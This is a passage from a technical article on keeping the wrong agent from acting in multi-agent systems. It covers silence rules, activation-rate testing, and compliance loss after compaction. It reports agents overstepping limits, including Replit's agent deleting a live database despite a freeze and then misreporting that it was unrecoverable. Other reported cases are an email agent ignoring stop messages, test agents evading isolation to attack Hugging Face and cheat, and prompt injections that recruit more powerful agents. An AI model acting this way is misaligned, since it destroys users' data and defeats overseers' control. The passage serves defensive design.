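If a wrong reply from the closure agent is nine times as bad as a missed one, because it might close the account, that agent should speak only when *p* is above 90%. For the billing agent, leaving the customer without an answer may be four times as bad as an unnecessary reply, in which case it should speak whenever *p* is above 20%. A model's own score from 1 to 5 is not a probability, so a developer would have to set the thresholds by testing. The calculation is still a reason to write a different silence rule for each agent instead of copying one into all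 four prompts.

A better record of the conversation may improve both rates at once. When Khan and colleagues replaced the agent's record of the meeting with a longer stretch of transcript, the share of points it recovered fell by 22 percentage points, and it repeated settled matters more often. In the support channel, a shared note such as "duplicate charge: billing is checking" could lead billing to answer and the other agents to stay silent.

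### Two agents that replied to each other for nine days

Silence matters most when agents can prompt one another, because each reply can trigger another. Shapira and colleagues tested this. One of the researchers, who owned neither agent, told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to act as relays on the chat platform Discord. Whenever one posted, the other was to respond with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The researcher then started the exchange with a question about how agents coordinate.

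The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Without being asked, the agents designed a protocol for coordinating with each other. Flux also set up a background job with no end date to keep checking for new messages from Ash.

Both agents kept replying because their instruction required a reply to every message and had no stopping condition, and each reply ended with a question that called for another. OpenClaw's default advice on when to speak would not have helped, since it includes being asked a question as a reason to respond. Both agents had also accepted a standing order from someone with no authority over them.

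The same agents could end a conversation when nobody had told them to continue. In an earlier attempt, the researcher asked Ash to compare notes with Flux about recent projects. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code for comparison. After about six minutes, Flux sorted out the confusion and ended the exchange.

The long conversation used only 60,000 tokens over nine days, which is less than 7,000 a day, or several pages of text. A similar conversation would be more serious between support agents that can issue refunds or close accounts.

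Shapira and colleagues report that the owner eventually intervened, but they describe the token count as a total "so far", so it isn't clear exactly when the exchange ended. Either agent could have ended it sooner by not replying, because the other would have had no new message to answer. If an agent withholds each reply with probability *s*, an exchange between two agents lasts 1/*s* turns on average, or 20 turns when *s* is 5%. The relay instruction brought *s* close to zero. An instruction to stop after five replies, or once neither agent had anything new to add, would have given the agents a reason to finish. A turn limit in the software would have ended the exchange even if the agents had ignored that instruction.

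## Testing whether only the right agents act

A company that tests its support system by checking whether customers got what they wanted will miss many wrong activations. If the refunds agent pays back the second charge before billing has confirmed the duplicate, the customer is satisfied and the run passes the test.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often agents broke a rule in runs that counted as successes. They ran three models as customer service agents for an airline and an online shop on τ-bench, a popular set of test tasks. GPT-5, one of the three models, then judged the transcripts. Of the runs that τ-bench counted as successes, between 27% (GPT-5) and 78% (Mistral Large 3 on the airline tasks) contained at least one violation, such as a forbidden action, a misstated policy or an invented price. Mistral completed 68% of the shop tasks and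 Kimi K2 Thinking 61%, but when violations counted as failures, Kimi led with 27% to Mistral's 16%. The researchers read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed about 95% of them.

These agents worked alone, and many of the violations were false statements, so the percentages don't apply to routing, but one of the study's checks does. For tasks with a list of expected actions, the researchers subtracted that list from the actions the agent performed. This is the same subtraction as R − A, with actions in place of agents, and ordinary code can do it. The check confirmed 155 of the 171 harmful or disallowed actions that the judge had reported.

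### Agents that solve the task by leaving their roles

A team can also reach the right answer while its members do work that the designer gave to somebody else. Osama, Ehab and AbuElkheir, in *On the Reliability of LLM Orchestration Under Horizontal Knowledge Partitioning*, looked for this in a logic puzzle about four houses and their residents, colours, pets and drinks. They split the clues among three agents. One had clues about what goes together, another had clues about position, and a third had clues about what to rule out. A language model acted as planner and chose which agent to query next. Afterwards, the researchers replayed every deduction and checked whether the agent could have made it from its own clues:

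role compliance = (checks − violations) / checks

Given instructions in plain English, the agents solved the puzzle with four violations and a compliance of 0.8889, which implies 36 checks. When the clues were written in the style of Prolog, a logic programming language, the agents solved it again, but with twelve violations and a compliance of 0.8095. The researchers then replaced the three language-model agents with programs that could only make valid deductions. Compliance rose to 1.0, but the team got stuck, making progress in five of 31 rounds.

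Osama and colleagues suspect that the language-model teams succeeded partly because their agents drew conclusions they had no grounds for. The evidence is thin because it comes from one puzzle and mostly from single runs, and nobody tested whether the teams would have failed without those conclusions. The check also counts ruling out an already eliminated option as a violation, though this could be harmless repetition. The puzzle can be solved with strict roles, since the team with logic programs solved it once the researchers added checks on the planner's steps.

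None of this was unintended activation in the sense used here, since the planner was free to call any of the three agents. But it shows that a test that records only agents' names can miss failures. If billing is the right agent for the double charge but sends the customer a cancellation form, R equals A even though the system has gone wrong. The test therefore needs a list of permitted actions for each agent as well as a list of permitted agents.

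### Building the test cases

A test case consists of a customer's message, any earlier conversation, and the authorised set at each step. The designer should write down the authorised set before running the system, because a plausible choice looks right to someone who has already seen it. It helps if two people label the cases separately. Where they disagree, the division of work among the agents is probably unclear, and the routing prompt probably is too.

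Some messages have more than one acceptable outcome. Cao and colleagues found τ-bench tasks that left out a legitimate way of handling the request, so an agent could lose marks for handling it that way. If the support company would accept either the billing agent acting or the triage agent asking a clarifying question, the label should list both.

The cases should cover at least these situations:

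| Kind of case | Customer's message | Authorised set |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | "Please close my account today." | {closure} |
| Ambiguous | "I was charged twice. Can I have my money back?" | {billing} |
| Misleading | "I was charged twice; fix it or I'll close my account." | {billing} |
| No agent | "Thanks, that's sorted." | none |

Clear cases catch a bad repair that misleading cases miss. If a designer rewrites the closure agent's description so strictly that the agent never acts, the system will pass every misleading case but fail the customer who wants to leave.

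### Running them

One run of a case proves little because a model can produce different output from the same input, as OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* points out. Cao and colleagues ran every task four times. GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of its runs on the shop's tasks, but succeeded all four times on only 58% of the tasks. A developer who had tried each task once would have greatly overestimated how dependable the agent was.

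For each run, the developer needs the trace as well as the answer. OpenAI's *Evaluate agent workflows* recommends grading traces with questions such as whether a handoff happened when it should have. The developer can answer that question by comparing the trace with the authorised sets, provided the trace includes tool calls and any activations caused by ordinary code, such as a fallback.

The test should use stand-in tools, which record a call without closing a real account, but it should run the real model on the same serving software as in production. Siddharth, Garai and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, tested a multi-agent system at IBM that helps engineers monitor computer systems. One agent kept repeating the same tool call because the serving software formatted messages in a way that made the model ignore the tools' results. The same agent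 had not shown this fault on a different model server. Tests with canned model output would have missed it. An earlier evaluation of the system checked only whether agents responded, so an agent that returned no chart still counted as working.

Old test results become unreliable when the prompt, the model or the list of agents changes. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the agent list can matter. Its 166 office tasks comprise 89 that called for subagents and 77 that a main agent could do efficiently alone. DeepSeek V4 Flash delegated needlessly on 9.0% of the 77 tasks when it had a choice of general-purpose subagents, and on 57.1% when six specialists replaced them. But its missed delegations fell from 52.8% to 16.8% of the other 89 tasks.

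Promptfoo's *OpenAI Agents*, a guide to a testing tool, warns that the default model in OpenAI's agent software can change between releases. A developer who hasn't specified a model could therefore change the router's model unintentionally by installing an update.

### Two rates

Call each run of a case a trial. For cases with a single routing step, the rates are

unintended activation rate = trials where R − A is not empty / all trials

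missed activation rate = trials where A − R is not empty / trials where A is not empty

Trials in which no agent should act don't count in the second denominator, because there is no agent to miss. For longer conversations, the same formulas work with steps in place of trials.

Suppose the company runs each of the four support cases five times, with these invented results:

| Case | What happened | Trials with an unintended activation | Trials with a missed activation |
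|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Closure acted 5 times | 0 | 0 |
| Ambiguous | Billing alone 4 times, refunds alone once | 1 | 1 |
| Misleading | Billing alone 3 times, closure alone once, both once | 2 | 1 |
| No agent | Nobody 4 times, closure once | 1 | not applicable |

The unintended activation rate is 4/20, or 20%. The missed activation rate is 2/15, or about 13%. The customer who complained about a double charge and heard only from the closure agent was left with an unsolved problem. If the refunds agent paid back a charge that really was a duplicate, that was the only unsolved problem among the 20 customers, and the task success rate would be 95%.

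Rates for individual agents are more useful for deciding what to repair. The closure agent lacked authority to act in 15 of the trials and acted in three of those (20%). The refunds agent lacked authority in all 20 and acted in one (5%). The developer should also check how many of the closure agent's three unauthorized activations included a tool call.

The 20% isn't a forecast for real customers, because a test set contains far more awkward messages than an ordinary day. If 90% of real messages are clear, 5% ambiguous, 1% misleading and 4% need no agent, the expected rate is

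0.90 × 0% + 0.05 × 20% + 0.01 × 40% + 0.04 × 20% = 2.2%

But an average weighted towards common requests can hide a failure on rare ones. In the IBM study, 289 of the 351 test requests belonged to the same agent, one of four, so a router that always chose that agent would have been right 82% of the time. The keyword router was right more than 90% of the time, yet it almost never sent data queries to the correct agent, because most of them were phrased like "Show me..." and the rules either classified them as chart requests or didn't match them. A language model routed most of these queries correctly, but in the deployed system it only received requests that no keyword rule had matched, so it couldn't correct the ones the rules had misrouted. The generator that produced the test requests also labelled which agent should handle each one, and no human checked the labels, so some could be wrong.

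As with silence rules, lowering one rate can raise the other. Ding and colleagues tested eight models with the specialist subagents. GPT-5.6 Sol missed only 7.8% of the tasks that called for delegation but delegated on 93.5% of those that didn't. MiniMax M3 showed the opposite pattern, missing 79.7% and delegating needlessly on 9.0%. These figures are similar to the two activation rates, but they measure whether the main agent called any subagent, not whether it called the right one. Needless calls in this test were also inefficient rather than forbidden. In 124 cases across the eight models, unnecessary delegation raised the cost of a task that still succeeded.

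### How many clean trials are enough

If the company fixes its prompt and then sees no unintended activations, the true rate could still be above zero. How high it could plausibly be depends on the number of trials.

If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

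(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true rate were higher than this, a test with no failures would happen less than one time in twenty. Twenty clean trials, the size of the support test above, are consistent with a true rate of up to about 15%, and a hundred are consistent with a rate of up to 3%. To claim a rate under 0.1%, the company needs about 3,000 clean trials (the exact formula gives 2,995). Even at a rate of 0.1%, a system that handles 10,000 requests a day would activate a wrong agent about ten times a day, and each further turn in a conversation adds another chance of activating one.

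A single unintended activation in 3,000 trials raises the upper bound to about 0.16%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, the company would have needed roughly 4,700 trials with only one failure. It should fix the number of trials in advance, because testing until the figures look good makes the bound unreliable.

Independence is the difficult condition to meet. Running the double-charge message 3,000 times shows how the system handles that message but very little about how it handles others. On τ-bench's shop tasks, for example, GPT-5 had a 79% success rate. If all the tasks had been equally hard, it would have succeeded four times out of four on 0.79⁴, or 39%, of them. It did so on 58%, so the failures must have clustered on particular tasks. For a claim about the whole support system, the trials should use 3,000 different messages drawn from the kind of traffic it will get. For a claim about the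 closure agent, all 3,000 should be messages on which that agent has no authority to act.

Few developers will label that many messages by hand. They can instead draw a large sample of messages in which nobody asked to close an account, and test only whether the closure agent stays inactive. Checking that a message doesn't ask for closure is quicker than identifying every agent authorised to act on it. The result still applies only to the tested versions of the prompt, model and agent list.

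### OrchestraBench

A random sample of messages may contain very few that mislead the router, so such messages should be tested separately. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this in *OrchestraBench* with 26 cases they wrote and labelled themselves. Each case had a task description and some flags, short labels of the kind that rule-based routers rely on. In 16 cases the flags matched the task. In the other ten, the description was clear but the flags were missing or misleading. The routers had to choose among four kinds of action: call a tool, run code, break the task into parts, or answer by reasoning alone.

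| Router | Flags match (16 cases) | Flags missing or misleading (10 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Always makes the same choice | 25% | 20% |
| Follows rules based on keywords and flags | 100% | 0% |
| Compares words in the description with a typical text for each choice | 88% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

The rule-based router got none of the ten misleading cases right. The language model got all ten, but so did the word-comparing router, which has no trained model, so these cases didn't require a language model. The difference was whether the router used the description. A support system that routes on a "cancellation" tag would have the same weakness if the tag appeared whenever a customer mentioned leaving.

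The researchers chose the ten cases to defeat flags, so the rule-based router's 0% score doesn't estimate how well such routers do on ordinary requests. With only ten cases, the study's 95% intervals are also wide, from 0 to 28% correct for the rule-based router and from 72 to 100% for the language model. The model answered all 26 cases correctly in three separate passes, but those 78 answers aren't independent trials because they repeat the same 26 questions. The routers also chose a kind of action, not a named agent, so the test doesn't measure unintended activation directly. Two agents with overlapping descriptions could be much harder to tell apart than "run code" and "answer by reasoning".

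Chen, Gu and colleagues then studied what happens after a fault occurs. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 work through a chain of arithmetic steps, each using the previous result, and inserted one of five faults through the prompt, running each fault 30 times. To see whether the setting mattered, they repeated the experiment with the same calculations presented as a loan application passing through four roles.

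| Inserted fault | Correct final answer, arithmetic | Correct final answer, loan application |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| The delegated task is ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| The context contains corrupted information | 0% | 0% |
| Agents' outputs conflict | 0% | 0% |
| An agent acts too early | 0% | 0% |

When the tool failed, the model did the sum without it. When the instruction was ambiguous, the model picked the intended operation in 30% of runs (95% interval, 13 to 47%). In another comparison on the arithmetic chain, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in only 10% of runs and Haiku 4.5 in 20%, so a stronger model didn't reliably compensate for a vague instruction. The billing agent faces a similar problem when it receives "Please sort it out".

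The faults the system never recovered from are called latent, because nothing signals that a step has failed. Retrying didn't help, since the fault was still in the prompt on the second attempt. The model made the same mistake, and the system took longer to detect it. Retrying has a similar limit in speaker selection, where a valid but wrong name never triggers a retry.

Errors spread further in longer chains. In 750 runs with chains of three to seven stages, a fault other than a tool failure corrupted an average of 0.93 later stages in the shortest chain and 4.67 in the longest. Much of this increase follows from the design, since every stage depends on the number from the one before. The ambiguous instruction did less damage than the latent faults at every length because the model sometimes interpreted it correctly.

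When researchers gave it the correct value from the previous stage, a model acting as router recovered from 83% of the latent faults, compared with 8% for simpler routers. In a second, larger run, its recovery fell from 67% to 8% when they took that value away. The model could use a trustworthy reference to repair an error but could hardly ever find the error alone. In the support system, the charge records could serve as such a reference for a claim about a payment, but another agent's summary of those records could repeat the error.

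All of these experiments used one Claude agent that played every stage of an artificial task, so separate agents with their own tools and instructions might behave differently. The method is easier to transfer than the numbers, because a developer can insert the faults that a particular system is likely to meet and compute R − A as usual. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing company systems, suggests testing with ambiguous handoff instructions and conflicting records between agents.

 

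For the support system, the developer could leave an earlier customer's request in the history, or have the billing agent promise a handoff without making one. To test AutoGen's fallback, the developer can replace the selector with a stand-in that returns two names three times in a row. The fallback always makes the same choice for the same inputs, so one trial is enough to show whether it activates the closure agent in that situation.

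## Why an instruction cannot guarantee that an agent stays out

Unlike AutoGen's fallback, an instruction telling the closure agent to stay silent may work in one run and fail in the next, even if nothing has changed. The model's chance of following the instruction also depends on the rest of its context, which grows during the conversation. The model receives the instruction as text alongside the customer's messages and the other agents' replies, any of which may contain something that looks like another instruction.

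### Small error rates over many turns

Suppose the support company now has six specialist agents in one shared channel. Billing is working on the double charge, and the other five have instructions to stay silent. If the conversation lasts 20 turns and every message prompts every agent, the five bystanders have 5 × 20 = 100 chances to break the rule. If they obey with probability *q* each time, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one breach is

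1 − *q*¹⁰⁰

| Compliance at each chance | At least one breach in one conversation | At least one breach in ten conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 1% | 10% |

If five agents each obey the rule 99% of the time, at least one will probably break it in a conversation of this length. Keeping the risk to 1% per conversation requires 99.99% compliance, and the company would need about 30,000 trials without a violation to demonstrate that rate.

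These chances are probably not independent, though, because a message that misleads one agent may mislead others running on the same model. In the extreme case, all five agents always make the same choice, so the conversation has only 20 separate chances for a breach. At 99% compliance, the probability of at least one breach then falls to 18%, but each breach means that five agents reply to the customer at once. The average number of unwanted replies is one per conversation whether the agents fail independently or together.

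Average compliance can also hide which customers are affected. Suppose the bystanders obey perfectly in nine conversations out of ten, but only 90% of the time in the tenth, because that customer keeps mentioning closing the account. Compliance still averages 99%, and only about one conversation in ten contains a breach, much better than 63%. But customers who keep mentioning closing their accounts are almost certain to hear from an agent that should have stayed silent.

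One breach can lead to others, because each unwanted reply becomes part of the history that the agents read next. This doesn't change the probability of the first breach.

### Compliance with many instructions

Recent tests have found compliance far below 99%, although most of them set harder tasks than staying silent. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models short writing tasks with 1 to 12 rules each, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs, and checked the answers with ordinary code. The best model, GPT-5.5, followed all the rules less than half the time when there were seven. Twelve of the 15 fell below half with three rules or fewer.

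The failures were nearly independent, so they compounded much as they do in the support channel. Asking models to plan their answers first made no difference. When models could correct an answer, or try up to five times, they handled only one or two more rules.

A silence rule may hold up better than most of the rules in this test. Vasileva found that adding rules hardly affected compliance with those that required a simple yes-or-no decision. Compliance fell most for rules that the model had to keep track of as it wrote. Deciding whether to reply is closer to a yes-or-no decision, although the agent may have to follow the whole conversation to make it. Even the three resistant rules that the paper singles out had pass rates of only 80 to 90%.

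Prompts for real agents can contain far more than 12 instructions. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews several studies of longer lists. In IFScale, models had to write a business report while following 500 instructions, each to include a particular word, and the best of 20 models followed 68% of them. Another study tested five models on lists of 10 to 160 rules. Once a list reached 80 rules, almost every answer from every model broke at least one, regardless of how the researchers formatted the list or where they placed it. A third study, AgentIF, used instructions from real agent applications, and the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of them.

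These figures can make a single silence rule look less reliable than it is, because a long answer that follows every important rule still counts as a failure if it breaks one formatting rule. A support company would learn more by checking the silence rule separately, with the rest of the prompt in place, and it should do the checking in code where possible. Kutomanov cites an experiment with ten instructions in which a judge model passed 66% of answers and a program passed 21%.

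Longer conversations also reduce compliance. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested eleven models over 50 turns with realistic rules about style, language and format. According to Kutomanov's summary, accuracy fell by more than 11% between the first and last turns when there was one rule, and by more than 38% when there were several. Ten of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and the other was a light version of Google's Gemini, so larger commercial models may do better. The software also kept only part of any conversation that became too long for a model, which may have removed a rule in some runs.

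### Rules that disappear from the context

An agent can't follow an instruction that is no longer in its context. When a conversation approaches the model's context limit, the software usually has a model summarise the history, then discards the original and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. The summary may record that billing is checking a charge but omit the customer's request that nobody else contact her.

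*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured the effect by giving seven models a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then a long stretch of ordinary work, and then a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule in any run while the full history was in the context, but after compaction the models broke it in 30% of runs.

The summary seems to have caused the breaches more than the length of the conversation did. In a closer analysis of five of the models, agents never broke a rule that the summary had kept, but broke 38% of those it had dropped. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) found the same pattern in another set of tests. None of its agents exceeded their authority when they had the full history or a summary that preserved the limits, but breaches rose substantially when the summary left the limits out.

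The choice of summariser can therefore matter as much as the choice of agent. In one of Chen's comparisons, the model GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used summaries written by a DeepSeek model. A company that switched to a cheaper model for summaries might make its agents less likely to follow their instructions, even if it changed neither the agents nor the instructions.

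Rules that only make sense within one organisation are most at risk. In the same experiments, compaction raised breaches by 50 percentage points for rules such as spending limits, but by only 6 points for rules that models often follow without being told, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. "Leave this customer to billing" is like a spending limit, because without the instruction a model has no reason to think that a helpful reply from another agent would be wrong.

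The rule's location also matters. After compaction, breaches rose by 50 points when Chen put the rule in a user's message, but did not rise when it was in the system message, which the software preserved. A designer should therefore put a standing silence rule in the system prompt, though this doesn't protect a restriction the customer adds mid-conversation.

Newer models with larger contexts need fewer summaries, but they can lose rules too. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary dropped about one of the three rules, and by the tenth about two were missing. In records of real sessions between people and coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as they dropped descriptions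 of what to build.

A missing rule doesn't always lead to a breach. When Chen gave the models no rule, they performed the action it would have forbidden in only 47% of runs, even though the request called for it. An agent that has lost its silence rule might still have no reason to speak.

### Pressure from the task and from other agents

An agent may also break a rule that is still in its context. PropensityBench, a test by Scale AI and academic researchers, gives agents both permitted and restricted tools. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Cheat When Operational Pressure Mounts, Research Shows*, agents used the restricted tools 18.6% of the time under low pressure. The rate more than doubled when they had less time or fewer steps. A closure agent that must resolve every complaint within two messages might therefore be more likely to step in than one with no such limit.

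Check Point, a security company, tested whether other agents' behaviour had a similar effect. Laurmaa, a research engineer at the company who worked on the experiment, describes it in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*. An agent on a finance team had to write a report using a file in a folder that its instructions prohibited it from opening. To comply, it had to say that it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, it read a board with messages from ten teammates. The researchers had written all the messages in advance, and they ran each version hundreds of times.

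Directly urging the agent to open the restricted folder made it less likely to do so. It opened the folder in 33% of runs without urging, but in 11% when teammates insisted that the restriction was no longer in force. Arguing that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks lowered the rate to 9%, and asking the agent to return a favour lowered it to 17%. In one reply, the agent called the rule "categorical".

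Seeing teammates change their minds had the opposite effect. In the main experiment, teammates first agreed to respect the restriction, then reported that they had reconsidered and opened the folder. They didn't ask the agent to do the same.

| Teammates who changed course | Runs in which the agent opened the folder |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| Four | 74% |
| Eight | 98% |

Laurmaa suggests that a change of course by teammates looks like evidence of new information, while open persuasion is easier to recognise as pressure. In more than 400 breaches, the agent never mentioned its teammates as a reason. It usually gave no explanation, and when it did, it cited an unverified message that the restriction had been lifted. So it may have concluded from its teammates' behaviour that the rule no longer applied, rather than knowingly broken the rule because they had.

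The 44% and 98% figures don't measure how often agents break rules in ordinary work. The researchers adjusted the scenario so that the agent would open the folder about half the time, which made changes in either direction easier to see. Laurmaa's article also doesn't name the model. Check Point sells the kind of protection the article recommends, software that blocks unauthorised actions by agents. An independent repetition with several models would make the result much more convincing.

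If the effect is real, it is another reason to doubt the independence assumption in the arithmetic above. Suppose the technical and refund agents both write "This one is for billing" and then answer the customer anyway. The closure agent could take their replies as a sign that bystanders may speak, and it could then comply much less often than the company measured when the others stayed silent.

### Text that an agent mistakes for an instruction

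Developers can mark which part of a model's input is the system prompt and which comes from a customer, and train the model to give the system prompt priority. But the model still has to interpret all of it as text. Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it's doing the break-in* (2026) describes the resulting weakness, in which an AI tool interprets untrusted content "as instructions instead of data". This is called prompt injection, and it means the model has followed an instruction that no authorised person gave it.

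In the support system, the customer might attach an old email that includes the sentence "Please close the account as soon as billing has finished." The email records an earlier conversation, but the closure agent could read the sentence as a request to act now. An attacker could write such a sentence deliberately, and a stricter silence rule might not help, because the attacker could also write that the rule's conditions had been met.

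Injected text can activate another agent. Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, which sells security tools for business software, found this in Now Assist, the AI platform of the business software company ServiceNow. Text in a record could lead a harmless-looking agent to recruit a more powerful one for a task that nobody had authorised. The agents changed records and sent information out by email, even though ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on.

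Three default settings made this possible. The available models supported a feature that lets agents find each other, the platform put agents deployed in the same place on the same team, and it marked each newly published agent as discoverable. So the eligible set was much larger than many administrators realised. The recruited agent also had the permissions of the person who had started the conversation, not those of the person who had written the malicious text. If an administrator had started the conversation, the agent could do a great deal.

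ServiceNow replied that the platform was working as intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly, as The Hacker News reported. This means that customers who want different behaviour have to change the settings themselves. AppOmni recommends that they:

- require a person to approve actions by powerful tools, such as those that change records or send email;
- leave off a setting that would let such tools run without approval;
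- put agents on separate teams, each with only the agents needed for one kind of task;
- monitor agents for actions that don't fit the original request.

AppOmni sells a product for the last of these, but the first three require only changes to ServiceNow's settings. Separate teams would also help even when there is no attacker, because a billing agent that misreads an ordinary complaint can't recruit the closure agent if it isn't on the same team.

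### Three incidents

In three widely reported incidents, people had told agents what not to do, and the agents did it anyway. The instruction failed for a different reason in each case, and other safeguards were missing or didn't work.

The first involved Replit, a company whose AI agent writes and runs software. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Fortune (2025) reports, based on Lemkin's social media posts, that the project was under a "code and action freeze" and that the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

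The agent later wrote that it had panicked, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. It also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, and he then restored it himself. It is clearer that the agent still had the access it needed to delete live data, so the freeze evidently depended on the agent following the instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by separating development databases from live ones "to prevent this categorically", according to Tom's Hardware. He also promised a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat.

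In February 2026, Summer Yue, who leads work on AI safety at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (her account is reproduced in Willison, 2026). This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software summarises the agent's history, and according to Yue the agent lost the instruction in the process. It then began deleting emails, more than 200 of them according to Çıtak (2026).

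Yue sent several messages from her phone telling the agent to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer it was using. As with Lemkin's agent, nothing outside the model required her approval before a deletion. Her messages were also only text for the agent to read, and they didn't halt the program.

The diagnosis is Yue's own, and another instruction may instead have encouraged the agent to act. She had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find beforehand, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she might have missed something. Her explanation does fit the compaction experiments well. Salle and colleagues cite a test in which rules such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" survived compaction only about 17% of the time, although most of the models tested were open-weight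 and had smaller contexts.

Huang argues in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (2026) that neither Replit's interface nor OpenClaw's treated the user's restriction as durable. Lemkin had written important restrictions in capital letters, but capital letters don't remove an agent's access.

The third incident was much larger. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which agents had to break into target programs. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

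The instructions clearly limited each agent to one specified weakness in its target and stated that any other approach would fail the test. The agents understood this and discussed it at length. They also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Many joined the attack because they thought it would help them and their peers cheat on the test. OpenAI later published some of the messages, and Laurmaa quotes one agent's reasoning: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

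Several other things had gone wrong. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. The targets came from the ExploitGym benchmark, and the ExploitGym paper estimates that around 30 to 40% of them are impossible to break into in the permitted way. According to Wijk and colleagues, impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also deliberately switched off its filters for dangerous cyber activity on one of the two main models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had failed to act on earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments.

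The agents influenced one another, much as in the Check Point experiment. On the day the attack took off, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board joined in. Multiplying separate probabilities would model this behaviour poorly, because the agents read about one another's progress and accepted assignments from one another. One researcher pointed out to the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why they accepted the assignments, but the investigation didn't cover this.

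The incident shows that an agent can understand a restriction and still not follow it, but the findings have limitations. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove confidential information from their report, though they say the report notes any important removal. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The agents were working on an unusual task with a strong incentive to cheat, so the incident isn't evidence that a support agent would knowingly ignore a silence rule.

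### When an instruction is good enough

An instruction that greatly reduces wrong activations is worth having even if it can't prevent all of them, and the evidence suggests that models are getting better at following instructions. Some people nevertheless conclude that instructions shouldn't count as safeguards at all. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, writes in an article about the Hugging Face attack that "A prompt is not a control." This is true if a control has to work whatever the model writes.

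In Vasileva's tests, GPT-5.2 satisfied all its rules in 18.8% of tasks and the newer GPT-5.5 in 64.2%. Claude Opus improved from 31.6% to 49.6% between versions 4.6 and 4.7. Similar progress on silence rules would make breaches much rarer in the support channel, where raising compliance from 99% to 99.9% cuts the chance of a breach in a 20-turn conversation from 63% to 10%.

Simple measures can also make an instruction more dependable. Chen found that adding the rule back after every summary eliminated the breaches caused by compaction and took about 47 tokens. In another study that Kutomanov reviews, models had to do a demanding second task while following instructions. They followed prohibitions almost as well as they did without the second task, and repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90–100%.

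These results still don't guarantee that an agent will stay out. Chen measured a 0% breach rate with the rule in view, but in a larger run with five models, the interval around that rate extended to 1.4%. At 1.4%, the probability of at least one breach in 100 independent chances would be 76%. Better models also wouldn't necessarily have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the agents involved had understood their instructions.

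Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on what the agent can do, so the same instruction could be good enough for one agent and unacceptable for another. At 99.9% compliance, the five bystanders produce an average of 0.1 breaches per conversation. If each breach is an unnecessary reply that costs the company 20 cents in wasted time and goodwill, the expected cost is 2 cents per conversation, but it rises to $20 if each breach closes an account and costs $200. These figures are invented for illustration.

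Mistakes that people can undo do less harm, provided that someone notices them. The company can withdraw a mistaken refund if its records show the payment, but not if it could only have learned of the refund from a message that the refund agent never sent. It also shouldn't rely on the agent to know whether an action is reversible. Lemkin's data was recoverable even though his agent had told him it wasn't.

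And even where code can block an action, a model or a person still has to interpret messages like "I want out".

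## Limiting in code which agents can act

If the software never starts the closure agent, it doesn't matter how the selector interprets a customer's threat to leave. This kind of limit works outside the model, so it holds whatever the model writes. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, calls instructions alone "a weak defense" and advises placing controls as close as possible to the effects they limit. For the support company, this means controlling which agent runs next and, separately, the tool that closes accounts.

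### Transition tables and selection functions

A transition table lists, for each agent, the agents that may act after it. When an AG2 group chat has such a table, the software offers the selector model only the agents listed for the last speaker, which prevents other agents from becoming eligible by accident.

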